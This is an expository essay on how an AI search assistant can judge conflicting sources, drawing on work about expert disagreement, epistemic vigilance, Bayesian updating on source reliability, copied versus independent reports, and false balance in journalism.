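An assistant might retrieve two studies of whether a new cancer drug is worth its price, a favourable one funded by a manufacturer and a critical one funded by a charity. The assistant may be unable to check the statistical models, but it can see how each team handles criticism. If one team answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman counts this as an indirect sign that the first team has greater expertise, but warns that a well-coached speaker can fake fluency.

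The test works only when sources have responded to each other, which is rare in search results. The false article about the penalty attacked the correct figure, but the truthful articles didn't rebut its claim because their writers had never seen it. A reader who judged the articles as a debate would conclude that the false one had won.

Agreement among experts helps only to the extent that they didn't copy one another. Credentials show that a profession has accepted someone's training. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement too, because examiners pass people who have mastered what the examiners believe.

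On interests, Goldman cites a survey of studies of new cancer drugs by Friedberg and colleagues. They found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well.

A source with such a motive provides the strongest evidence when it reports something against its own interest. Suppose half of all new drugs are worth their price, and company-sponsored studies reach an unfavourable conclusion about 2% of the good ones and 8% of the bad ones, or 5% overall, as in the survey. A company-sponsored study without an unfavourable conclusion then barely changes the odds that the drug is good, multiplying them by 98/92, or about 1.07. An unfavourable conclusion cuts the odds to a quarter (2/8).

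Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson in 2000 can't check a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day can. Someone who is repeatedly right about such predictions must know something that others don't. An assistant could check a source's past forecasts against what happened, or a publisher's accounts of bills against the final text once it is public. It would probably find no usable record for the two drug studies, and Goldman accepts that laypeople often won't have one.

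*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply from 2024, is more pessimistic. It agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling a dispute between experts by judging the issue themselves, but argues that judging the experts won't reliably lead them to a better justified view either. This objection is hard to answer when both teams are well qualified and have similar records. It has less force when one of the "experts" is a front group, as with minimumwage.com, where a couple of minutes of searching was enough to find this out.

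### Reputation can be borrowed too

Goldman distinguishes real experts from people whom others believe to be experts. Lateral reading mostly shows whom others believe to be experts. The American College of Pediatricians, in *Commentary on a Stanford University Study* (2017), made this complaint about the research that had rated it unreliable. It called the fact-checkers "opinion-checkers" who had looked up critics' opinions of the organisation and ignored its bullying article and the article's references.

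The College has an obvious interest in the matter, but part of the criticism is sound. Scores on the first task depended on whether people described the two organisations correctly, not on whether what either had written about bullying was true, and an unpopular group can publish an accurate article. The objection doesn't apply to the other two tasks, because who created a website and who paid for a lawsuit are matters of fact.

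The best way to check a source's reputation is to trace it to its origin. One fact-checker read on SourceWatch that the Employment Policies Institute was a front group. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story, which quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no evidence that it had an office there. Her verdict therefore rested on a named reporter's firsthand observation. If the citation had led only to a site repeating another site's opinion, her verdict would have deserved much less weight.

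Assistants look up a publisher's reputation with a search engine, so rankings influence that check too. One historian searched for "minimum wage.com" and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding words such as "funding" or "who is behind" to the search can help, as can skipping what the organisation wrote about itself.

### Official sources and the powerful

Some people pass the newsroom tests more easily than others, though the tests look neutral. Suppose a police officer and a detainee give different accounts of an arrest. Both were there, but the officer can speak under his own name, has a written report and works for an institution with a press office. The detainee may have no documents and may have good reason to stay anonymous. A journalist who applies the tests mechanically will favour the officer before looking into what happened.

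In the 1967 essay *Whose Side Are We On?*, the sociologist Howard Becker argued that people in any ranked organisation or society assume that those at the top have the fullest information and the right to define how things are. He called this the "hierarchy of credibility". It resembles a search ranking in that a speaker's rank stands in for evidence about the claim.

Stuart Hall and colleagues applied a similar idea to news in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of the British panic over mugging in the early 1970s. Journalists worked to deadlines and had to appear impartial, so they turned to ministers, judges and the police. Those officials became "primary definers", whose account of the problem came first and set the terms of the debate. Critics could get into the story, but usually by answering a question that officials had framed. Reporters could produce this result without being biased,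 just by following the rules of their profession.

Later scholars, notably Philip Schlesinger, objected that officials often contradict each other and that outsiders sometimes succeed in defining an issue. Official sources are also still useful despite the criticism of them. The Treasury is an excellent source on what its enforcement guidance contains, but a much weaker one on whether the guidance works. An assistant can ask what an official is in a position to know, and what the official stands to lose if the answer is embarrassing. A police force describing its own conduct has a motive to protect itself, even if it was close to the events and has documents to support its account.

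Rating schemes can partly account for the problem. NewsGuard can fail a government-owned outlet on its most heavily weighted criterion if the outlet quotes the government's false claims accurately but uncritically. But it still awards points for naming staff and disclosing funding, which is easier for an established company than for a dissident who would be in danger if named.

### Good outlets err, and obscure ones can be right

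In November 2022, AP wrongly reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. The Free Speech Center's *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile strike error* reports that the story attributed this to a "senior U.S. intelligence official" and at first didn't explain why the official was anonymous, although AP's rules require an explanation. AP dismissed a reporter and reviewed its sourcing practices.

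An assistant that looked only at the publisher would have given the report close to full weight. Checking the attribution would have turned up an unnamed official and no explanation, both warning signs under AP's own standards. The assistant would still have needed to notice the correction, which an old snippet or a copy on another site may not include.

Low-quality sites often reproduce articles from agencies such as AP, as Lin and colleagues note, so a page on a poor site can be accurate because a good newsroom wrote it. The assistant should then credit the original author and check that the copy is faithful.

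Obscure sources are also sometimes right when well-regarded ones are wrong. Suppose a well-regarded outlet's report multiplies the odds of a claim by 9, and an unknown site's report multiplies them by 2. The two worked independently and contradict each other, exactly one is right, and nothing else favours either side. The odds are then 9 to 2 that the well-regarded outlet is right, a probability of about 82%. The unknown site would be right in 2 out of every 11 such disputes, which is too often for an assistant to leave it out. If that site links to the text of the Act and the other outlet offers only its own summary, the assistant should open the link before looking up either publisher.

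## The case for judging the claim and counting independent support

Looking up a publisher shows how often it is right, but not whether a particular article is wrong. An assistant can also examine the claim itself, checking whether a penalty of $8.7 million fits what it knows about similar laws and whether any source that didn't get the figure from that article also reports it. Psychologists have studied how people make these checks, and probability theory shows how much weight the checks deserve.

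### Why listeners need a filter

The theory of epistemic vigilance starts from a conflict of interest between listeners, who want true and useful information, and speakers, who want to affect their listeners and can do so with or without telling the truth. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that listening exposes people to deception, which could cancel or even outweigh its benefits. Since people still rely heavily on what others tell them, they must be able to filter it well enough for both speakers and listeners to benefit on average. Sperber had earlier argued, in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001), that many false beliefs spread because communication is working properly, at least from the speaker's point of view.

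Part of the filter is judging whether the speaker is both competent and honest, and either can vary with the subject and the occasion. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but a less reliable one when she is selling a print.

The rest of the filter concerns content. To understand a statement, a listener has to bring related beliefs to mind, and with little extra effort may notice that the statement contradicts them. The listener's response then depends on how firmly they trust the belief and the speaker. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses the report. If Gil looks about 22 but says he is 29, the listener corrects the guess, because Gil knows his own age. The hard case is when the listener is confident in both the belief and the speaker, and has to give up some confidence in one of them.

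Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, has since defended the theory under the name "open vigilance". In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues against the common view that people are gullible. People tend to reject messages that clash with what they already think, but a good argument or a trusted source can still change their minds.

An assistant can run the same checks, using what it learned in training and what it has read so far as its background beliefs, but it may not do so. Pradhan and Goley (2026) found in *Trust, but Don't Verify* that models able to spot an impossible statistic presented on its own still gave it weight when several sources disagreed.

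### Children and speakers who make mistakes

Some of the best evidence for vigilance comes from children too young to have had lessons in judging sources. In the early study *Trust in Testimony*, three- and four-year-olds heard one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. Children who could say which speaker was unreliable then preferred the other speaker's names for new objects.

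Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, tested whether children could also choose between speakers who were right only some of the time. The children watched films in which two women named four everyday objects, such as a ball or a shoe. The women then gave conflicting made-up names to unfamiliar objects, such as a sprinkler head, and the experimenter asked the children what each object was called. A child who chose at random would side with the more accurate woman half the time.

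| Accuracy of the two women on familiar objects | Three-year-olds who sided with the more accurate one | Four-year-olds who did |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

The three-year-olds apparently lost trust in anyone who made a single mistake, so they preferred neither woman when both had made one. The four-year-olds compared how often each woman was wrong. In a second experiment, they still preferred names given by a woman who had been right 75% of the time to names given by one who had been right 25% of the time.

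Mascaro and Sperber (2009) report in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* that three-year-olds already prefer a kind speaker to a mean one, but that children don't grasp that a known liar's statement is false until they are about four. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* and found a medium-to-large preference for knowledgeable speakers.

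Children may do much of this with rules of thumb. They expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice, as Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out. But from age three, they also ask someone good at naming toys what a toy is called, and take a broken toy to someone good at repairs.

### Do people believe by default?

A rival view holds that people automatically believe a statement when they read it, and that rejecting it, if they do so at all, comes later and takes further effort. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert drew this conclusion from experiments he ran with colleagues, in which participants read statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star". A signal then told them whether each statement was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true.

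Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. They cite later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which people did not automatically accept statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father".

The child studies partly support the default view. Corriveau, one of Pasquini's co-authors, found that three-year-olds preferred a neutral speaker to an inaccurate one, but did not prefer an accurate speaker to a neutral one. The children seemed to watch for mistakes and take accuracy for granted.

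The communication researcher Timothy Levine has developed the default view into truth-default theory, according to which people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. He argues that this usually serves them well because most people are honest most of the time. In *The Evolution of Testimony*, a 2013 reply to Sperber and colleagues, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian uses Levine's work to argue that vigilance contributes little to the reliability of what people hear.

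Michaelian's main evidence is that people are bad at spotting lies. They judge correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many rely on signs that don't work. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. But of 46 studies that tested this, only five found that liars look away more than truth-tellers do, and six found the opposite.

Levine thinks even the extra four points come from a few very bad liars. Michaelian explains this with a test of 100 true-or-false questions. If ten questions are so easy that everyone gets them right and the other 90 are so hard that everyone guesses, the average score will be 10 + 45 = 55. The average is above 50 because ten of the questions are easy, though it could be mistaken for slight ability in the students.

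Michaelian also doubts that the child studies show much. The experimenters had told the children which speaker was bad, or had let them watch that speaker make mistakes. So the children showed they could use a track record, which is different from recognising an unreliable stranger.

Sperber's published response, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), maintains that honesty is largely an effect of vigilance. Speakers tell the truth partly because listeners might catch them if they didn't. The 2010 paper had also raised the question of how people who trust by default could notice that a situation calls for suspicion unless they were already paying some attention.

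The lie-detection results matter less for an assistant than they seem to, because Michaelian's argument concerns detection at the moment of speaking. He accepts that people often uncover lies later from physical evidence or third parties, and an assistant can look for such evidence before it answers. His explanation of why people are honest is more relevant. Mental effort, guilt and the risk of a bad reputation discourage people from lying. These deterrents may barely affect the owner of an anonymous website, so default trust is much harder to justify on the open web than in conversation.

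Repetition is another problem for the view that people filter well. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate the same plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings of repeated statements rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, whether the statements were true or false. The usual explanation for this illusory truth effect is that familiar statements are easier to process and so feel truer. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition also made people more willing to accept statements that contradicted what they knew, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots.

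Defenders of vigilance can answer that a half-point change rarely turns disbelief into belief. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh also found in 2020 that when people had to rate the truth of each statement on first seeing it, the effect disappeared for statements they knew enough to judge. Vigilance may therefore work best when someone has a reason to use it. A developer can give an assistant that reason by telling it to assess each claim as it reads.

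### How a claim and its source affect each other

Readers have to judge a source and its content together. If a normally careful site reports something absurd, a reader should believe the claim a little more than before and trust the site a good deal less. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and colleagues study this with Bayesian models, which update the probability that the claim is true and the probability that the source is reliable at the same time. The simple version below follows the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann.

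Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a site is reliable. A reliable site publishes a claim if and only if it is true. An unreliable site publishes it half the time, whether or not it is true. If the claim is true, the chance that the site publishes it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the claim is false, the chance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The claim's appearance on the site therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, the figure used in the earlier examples.

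Now suppose the site gives a penalty so much larger than those in similar laws that the assistant had put its probability at 10%. The update has three steps:

- chance of seeing the report: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26
- chance that the claim is true, given the report: (0.1 × 0.8)/0.26 = 31%
- chance that the site is reliable, given the report: (0.6 × 0.1)/0.26 = 23%

The report tripled the probability of the claim but cut trust in the site by more than half, so the next claim from that site deserves less weight. The table gives results for this claim and two that seemed more plausible at the start.

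| Probability of the claim before the report | Probability after | Trust in the site after (60% before) | Likelihood ratio of the site's next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 23% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 4 |
| 90% | 97% | 73% | 6.4 |

People do something similar. In experiments published in 2018, Collins, Hahn, von Gerber and Olsson found that when a source made an unexpected claim, participants lowered their opinion of the source without being asked to. Participants also gave more weight to claims from sources they considered reliable.

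The table also shows a danger, which is that the same report can drive two readers apart. Suppose they start with equal trust in a site, and it reports a claim that one had given a 10% chance and the other 90%. The first now trusts the site at 23% and the second at 73%. The site's next report will push them further apart, since the first will multiply the odds of the reported claim by 1.6 and the second by 6.4. Both have followed the rules of probability without learning whether the site was right. An assistant whose training left it with a mistaken belief would lower its trust in the sites that could correct it.

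Hahn and colleagues call this expectation-based updating and compare it with outcome-based updating, in which people adjust their trust only after finding out what was true. Outcomes are better evidence, but they are often unavailable when an assistant has to answer. The assistant can reduce the danger by testing a source on facts it can verify elsewhere, and by changing its trust in the source only slightly when it is unsure of its own prior belief.

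A dishonest site could exploit the same arithmetic. If it publishes three claims that the assistant already considers 90% likely, the assistant's trust in it rises from 60% to 90%, and its next claim multiplies the odds by about 18. These figures depend on the false assumption that an unreliable site would get those easy claims right only half the time. Anyone can copy the correct date of a law, so an accurate date is almost no evidence that the penalty is accurate.

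### Three reports, or one report three times

Content checks work badly when several answers seem equally plausible. A model's background knowledge could not settle whether an invented law sets its maximum penalty at $2.5 million or $3 million. The assistant then has to rely on who else reports the figure and how they got it.

If three sources support a claim, their combined likelihood ratio is:

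ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first × ratio of the third, given the other two

If the three sources are independent and each has a ratio of 4, their combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Starting from even odds, the odds are then 64 to 1 in favor of the claim, a probability of about 98.5%. If the second and third sources copied the first, and would have done so whether or not it was right, each has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is then 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, which gives a probability of 80%. An assistant that mistakes the copies for independent reports will calculate a 1 in 65 chance that the claim is wrong, when the chance is 1 in 5.

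Sources are independent when their errors are unrelated. Accurate sources will still agree, because they describe the same fact. Whether sources are independent also depends on the question. Two reporters at a press conference are independent witnesses to what the minister announced, but if the minister's figures are wrong, both reports will repeat the error. Three journalists who each read the text of the Act share an origin, but they are independent on what the penalty is, because the Act itself sets the penalty and each journalist can be wrong only by misreading it.

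Agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence even when each source is poor. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this point in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who tell the same story without having spoken to each other. Suppose two independent sites each give the right figure 20% of the time and otherwise pick at random from 100 wrong ones. Both will be right in 4% of cases, and they will agree on the same wrong figure in 0.64%. If they agree, the odds are more than 6 to 1 that they are right. Real mistakes are less random than this, because people tend to repeat an outdated figure or misread the same table. But a match on an exact number still counts for more than a match on a yes-or-no question.

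### Can a copy add any weight?

Philosophers disagree about whether a source that depends on another can ever add support. Goldman counts agreement from other experts as evidence for choosing between experts, but he considers the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. He calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. Once a layperson knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement is equally likely whether the opinion is true or false. The agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no support, however many followers there are.

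In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), David Coady objected that this doesn't hold for dependent opinions in general, and gave a qualified defence of going by how many people hold a view. He argued that followers choose whom to follow, and some may choose well. In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey argued that people can rely on someone else's word and still think for themselves, for example by watching for signs that the speaker is unreliable and being ready to drop the belief if they find any.

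Suppose a newspaper checks a rival's story before repeating it, and repeats 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones. Its repetition has a ratio of 80/40, or 2. Two newspapers that check separately would turn the original 4 to 1 into 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, well above the 4 that copies deserve and well below 64. By this formula, Goldman is right about sources that repeat everything, and Coady and Lackey are right about those that sometimes refuse. Applying it means estimating how often a given source would have rejected the claim if it were false. A site that automatically republishes a news feed probably never would.

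Refusals to repeat a story also count as evidence against it. Those newspapers decline to repeat 20% of true stories and 60% of false ones, so a refusal divides the odds that the story is true by three. Refusals are harder to see, though, because a search for the claim won't show that an editor considered the story and rejected it.

Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, which shows how independent thinkers can end up copying each other. Suppose people take turns choosing between two answers, A and B. Each has a private clue that doubles the odds of one answer, and each can see the earlier choices. If the first two choose A, their clues together put the odds at 4 to 1 for A. A third person whose clue favours B still finds A more likely, at 2 to 1, and chooses A. Everyone after that also chooses A, whatever their own clue. A hundred people may each choose reasonably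 and all agree, even though their choices reveal only two clues.

### The illusion of consensus

People often fail to make these distinctions. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) ran five online experiments, each with 240 American adults in three groups of 80. In the first experiment, one group read four news articles arguing that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article arguing the opposite. A second group read the same set, but the four positive articles all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

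If people counted original sources, the second group should have matched the third. It came much closer to the first.

| Experiment | Four experts compared with one article per side | One expert cited four times compared with one article per side | Four experts compared with one expert cited four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 points | +13 | +2 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 | +1 |
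| News articles, with sources recalled before rating | +14 | +11 | +3 |
| Only people who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 | +6 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 | +19 |

Inattention doesn't explain the result. Participants were good at identifying the sources they had read, and in the first experiment the pattern stayed the same among those who identified every source correctly.

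A reasonable person might give copied news some credit, assuming that four journalists wouldn't all quote a bad expert. Coady and Lackey make a similar argument. Yousif and colleagues therefore switched to student essays in their second experiment, because students couldn't have verified the economics. The result hardly changed, though readers could still have assumed that the students had picked the most persuasive source.

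In the fourth experiment, people said beforehand whether they would find articles more believable if they had separate sources or shared one. Half chose separate sources, 33% saw no difference, and 16% chose a shared source. Even those who chose separate sources did not rate the two kinds of agreement significantly differently. This is weak evidence, because each group had only about 40 such people, too few to rule out a real difference of six points.

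The bear experiment shows that people can discount articles that repeat the same source. The articles quoted students who said that they had, or hadn't, seen a bear on the school grounds. When four articles relied on one student, readers gave them little more credit than a single article. This result also helps address the possibility that the illusory truth effect raised ratings in the first experiment, where readers of four positive articles met the same case four times. The same repetition in the bear stories raised ratings by only four points. Repetition alone therefore can't account for a gap of 11 to 14 points in the other experiments, unless it affects belief in claims about economics differently from belief in claims about bears.

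More likely, readers know what makes two sightings separate but are less sure about economic forecasts, where two experts may well have used the same data. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes reported in 2022 that people were better at telling real agreement from copied agreement when the experimenters made clear that the original sources had worked from separate data. Agreement still influences people strongly. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims after seeing posts by other people, and almost all of them moved towards the consensus.

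Language models vary even more than people seem to in how much they respond to whether evidence is independent. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), changing whether reports rested on shared or independent evidence shifted models' choices by anywhere from almost nothing to 70 percentage points.

### When reports go round in a circle

On the web, a claim from a single source can easily look like a consensus. Yousif and colleagues cite research by Harvey and colleagues (2018), which found that more than 80% of the blogs it studied that deny climate change relied on one person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had done no relevant research.

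Sometimes a claim even ends up as evidence for itself. In 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. *The New Yorker* reported in 2014 that the name had since appeared in *The Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from a university press. Wikipedia's article later cited a newspaper as evidence for the name, so a reader who checked would have found a respectable source that had probably taken the name from that same article. By then some people were using the name, so the invented claim had become partly true.

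Judging each publisher separately would not have exposed this, because the newspapers had good reputations. An assistant that multiplied their likelihood ratios would have become almost certain. Sorting the reports by date would have helped, because none came before the edit.

The text can also show signs of copying. Two articles that share an unusual phrase or quotation probably share an origin. A shared mistake is even better evidence. Scholars who compare old manuscripts use this rule to work out which scribe copied from which, because many scribes can copy a sentence correctly but few will independently make the same odd error. If two sites both say that the penalty is $8.7 million and cite the compliance review that doesn't exist, an assistant can be fairly sure that they trace back to one source.

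An assistant often can't tell whether a second report is independent or copied from the first. Suppose the chance of each is 50%. A copy would repeat the claim whether it was true or false, while an independent report might make it 80% of the time if true and 20% if false, a likelihood ratio of 4. The chance of seeing the second report is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, well below 2.5, the midpoint between 1 for a copy and 4 for an independent report. Even a 10% chance of copying lowers the ratio from 4 to about 2.9. With doubts of this size, an assistant would usually gain more from opening the document that the reports cite than from finding another page that agrees with them.

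## The case for reporting the disagreement and leaving the verdict to the reader

Opening the document that several reports cite will settle some conflicts, but an assistant may find no original document, or two good studies with opposite results. It could still pick the more likely answer. On another view, it should often tell the reader who says what and on what grounds, without choosing an answer.

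### Why an assistant might hold back a verdict

One reason to report the disagreement is that readers know better than the assistant how bad a mistake would be for them. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence someone needs before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a sauce contains no peanuts, because two recipes leave them out and one includes them. "No peanuts" is a useful answer for most people, but someone with a severe allergy needs to hear about the third recipe, and the assistant usually can't tell which of them is asking.

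People also ask assistants because they don't want to weigh the sources themselves. A doctor who handed a patient two contradictory studies and no opinion wouldn't show them much respect. The peanut example therefore better supports reporting the disagreement with an opinion than reporting it without one.

Scale is another reason to leave the verdict to the reader, because people who take their verdicts from one system share its mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results pages, reach 2.5 billion users a month. Suppose 101 readers judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out (a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem). If all 101 instead adopt the verdict of an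 assistant that is right 90% of the time, the majority will be right only 90% of the time.

The assistant makes each reader in the example much better off but the group worse off, and when it is wrong nobody is left to point it out. Anyone spreading a false claim also needs to fool only one system. In practice the group loses less than this, because readers who all see the same search results aren't independent to begin with. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* quotes a related objection from the researchers Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, that language models used for search "take away transparency and user agency".

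Assistants also judge mixed evidence unreliably. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied systems that read many documents and write long reports. For each conclusion, one model collected support from the cited documents, a second looked for evidence that contradicted or limited it, and a third scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence. On one set of research questions, 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol were materially overstated, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A reader of such a report may never learn that the sources disagreed.

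Asking models for balanced answers doesn't help much. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 contentious questions with web pages on both sides. About 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 mini's answers were supported by at least one page and contradicted by at least one other. Telling the model to be balanced reduced this to 50%. Models also rarely abstain when they have to choose between conflicting sources.

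An assistant may still judge better than a hurried reader with a page of links. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse. If chatbots withheld a verdict on well-known falsehoods like these, readers would lose a judgment that chatbots make fairly well.

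### What journalists learned about balance

News reporters have long handled disputed claims by attributing them. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman called this a "strategic ritual" in a 1972 article. A reporter who can't check a senator's claim about a missile quotes the senator, then quotes someone who disagrees. Both quotations are accurate, so nobody can fault the reporter, even though one of the claims must be false.

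Giving both sides equal attention misleads readers when the evidence strongly favours one, a problem critics of journalism call false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff analysed 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6% emphasised doubts about it, and 6% reported only the human contribution. Most climate scientists by then accepted that humans were contributing.

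Some of the articles in the 53% may have been fair when they appeared. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews the research, first reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995, seven years into the period. Newspapers have since changed. Lucy McAllister and colleagues examined 4,856 articles from five countries, published between 2005 and 2019, and judged that about 90% represented the science accurately. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need a climate change denier for balance, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny the result of a football match.

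Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, proposed weight-of-evidence reporting as an alternative in 2005. Reporters find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell readers, along with describing the dissent, but don't have to decide who is right. Some AI developers ask for something similar in their written guidance for models.

Experiments support the worry about false balance. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke gave more than 300 people different news articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read a balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided. In a 2016 paper, Derek Koehler showed people how many economists agreed and disagreed with various statements. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling near-unanimous questions from divided ones,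 even though they could see the exact counts.

A sentence giving the numbers can help, but it may not undo the effect of giving each side a paragraph of equal length. Megan Imundo and David Rapp found in 2022 that false balance lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change, and that a statement about the weight of evidence reduced the effect. An assistant should probably also give each side space in proportion to the evidence for it.

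Weight-of-evidence reporting still requires judgement, because a language model has to estimate how much independent evidence each side has. On a climate question, for example, the model judges what climate scientists have found rather than judging the climate itself, which is usually easier to do and easier for others to check.

### Different conflicts need different answers

Much of the argument about balance concerns real disputes, but search results often conflict for more ordinary reasons. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), by Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, most of them at Google, sorts conflicts by cause and says how a model should respond to each.

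Sources sometimes disagree only because some are out of date. Suppose a user asks how many people have visited the International Space Station, and the assistant finds 279 as of March 2024, 258 as of May 2022 and 244 as of September 2021. All three figures could have been right when published. The assistant should give the latest one with its date. It may mention the others as older counts, but it should not present them as rival estimates.

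Sometimes sources disagree because one of them is wrong. One page reports that the fifth season of the TV series *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017 and ended on 30 May. Another gives 30 May as the release date, apparently confusing the last episode with the first. Cattan and colleagues want the assistant to answer "4 April" and ignore the mistake. That works for a trivial error, but readers may well come across the false $8.7 million penalty from Shah and Ozgur's test elsewhere, so it would be worth adding a sentence on why that figure is wrong.

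Sources that seem to disagree may be answering different questions, in which case there is no debate to report. King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the world's largest by land area, while sources name Atlanta's as the busiest by passengers. Someone who asks for the "biggest" airport needs both facts and an explanation of how the two measures differ.

Web pages disagree about whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. One cites a few small studies in which patients lost weight and needed less insulin, another advises people with diabetes not to fast, and a third calls fasting an effective treatment for type 2. Cattan and colleagues want a neutral summary of these positions. An answer that weighed the evidence would add that the studies were small and that a finding about type 2 diabetes doesn't cover type 1.

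To test models, the researchers collected 458 questions, most with about ten Google results. Trained annotators labeled the conflict in each set of results. The researchers then checked whether each model's answer took the form they wanted. The table shows the share of answers that did for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode.

| Conflict in the results | Ordinary prompt | Model first labels the conflict itself | Model receives the correct label |
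|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Different questions answered | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated or false information | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36% | 73% | 88% |

When the sources really disagreed, the model often gave only one view or strongly favoured one. When there was no conflict, or only an outdated page, its typical mistake was to express doubt or offer several possible answers. Its answers improved greatly when it was given the correct type of conflict, which suggests that it could write the right kind of answer but didn't recognise which kind was needed. Of the five models asked to name the type of conflict, the best was right 65% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing "none".

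The test provides little evidence about deliberate falsehoods, because the annotators found only five cases of misinformation. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025, though the 2026 studies of overstated conclusions suggest that newer models still obscure disagreement.

An assistant that uses the taxonomy still has to take sides. If it classifies a page denying human-caused warming as opinion, it summarizes the page neutrally, and if it classifies the page as misinformation, it leaves the page out. It makes that judgment at an earlier step, where the reader can't see it. Treating every contradiction as a disagreement worth reporting is no safer. Liu and colleagues' score counts a claim as conflicted if one page supports it and another contradicts it, whatever the quality of the pages. By that measure, the flat statement that the University of Warsaw opened in 1816 scores worse as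 soon as someone adds a fabricated page with another year.

### Do readers judge for themselves?

Leaving the verdict to readers assumes that they will look at the evidence, but they mostly don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

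Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier account of the same data, reports that 88% of the Overviews cited three or more sources. It is uncertain whether the Overviews caused people to click less, because the researchers only observed what people did, but the gap remained after they accounted for the length and wording of the search. An unopened link isn't always a failure, since someone looking up a film's running time has little reason to check it. The data don't separate such searches from those where sources disagreed.

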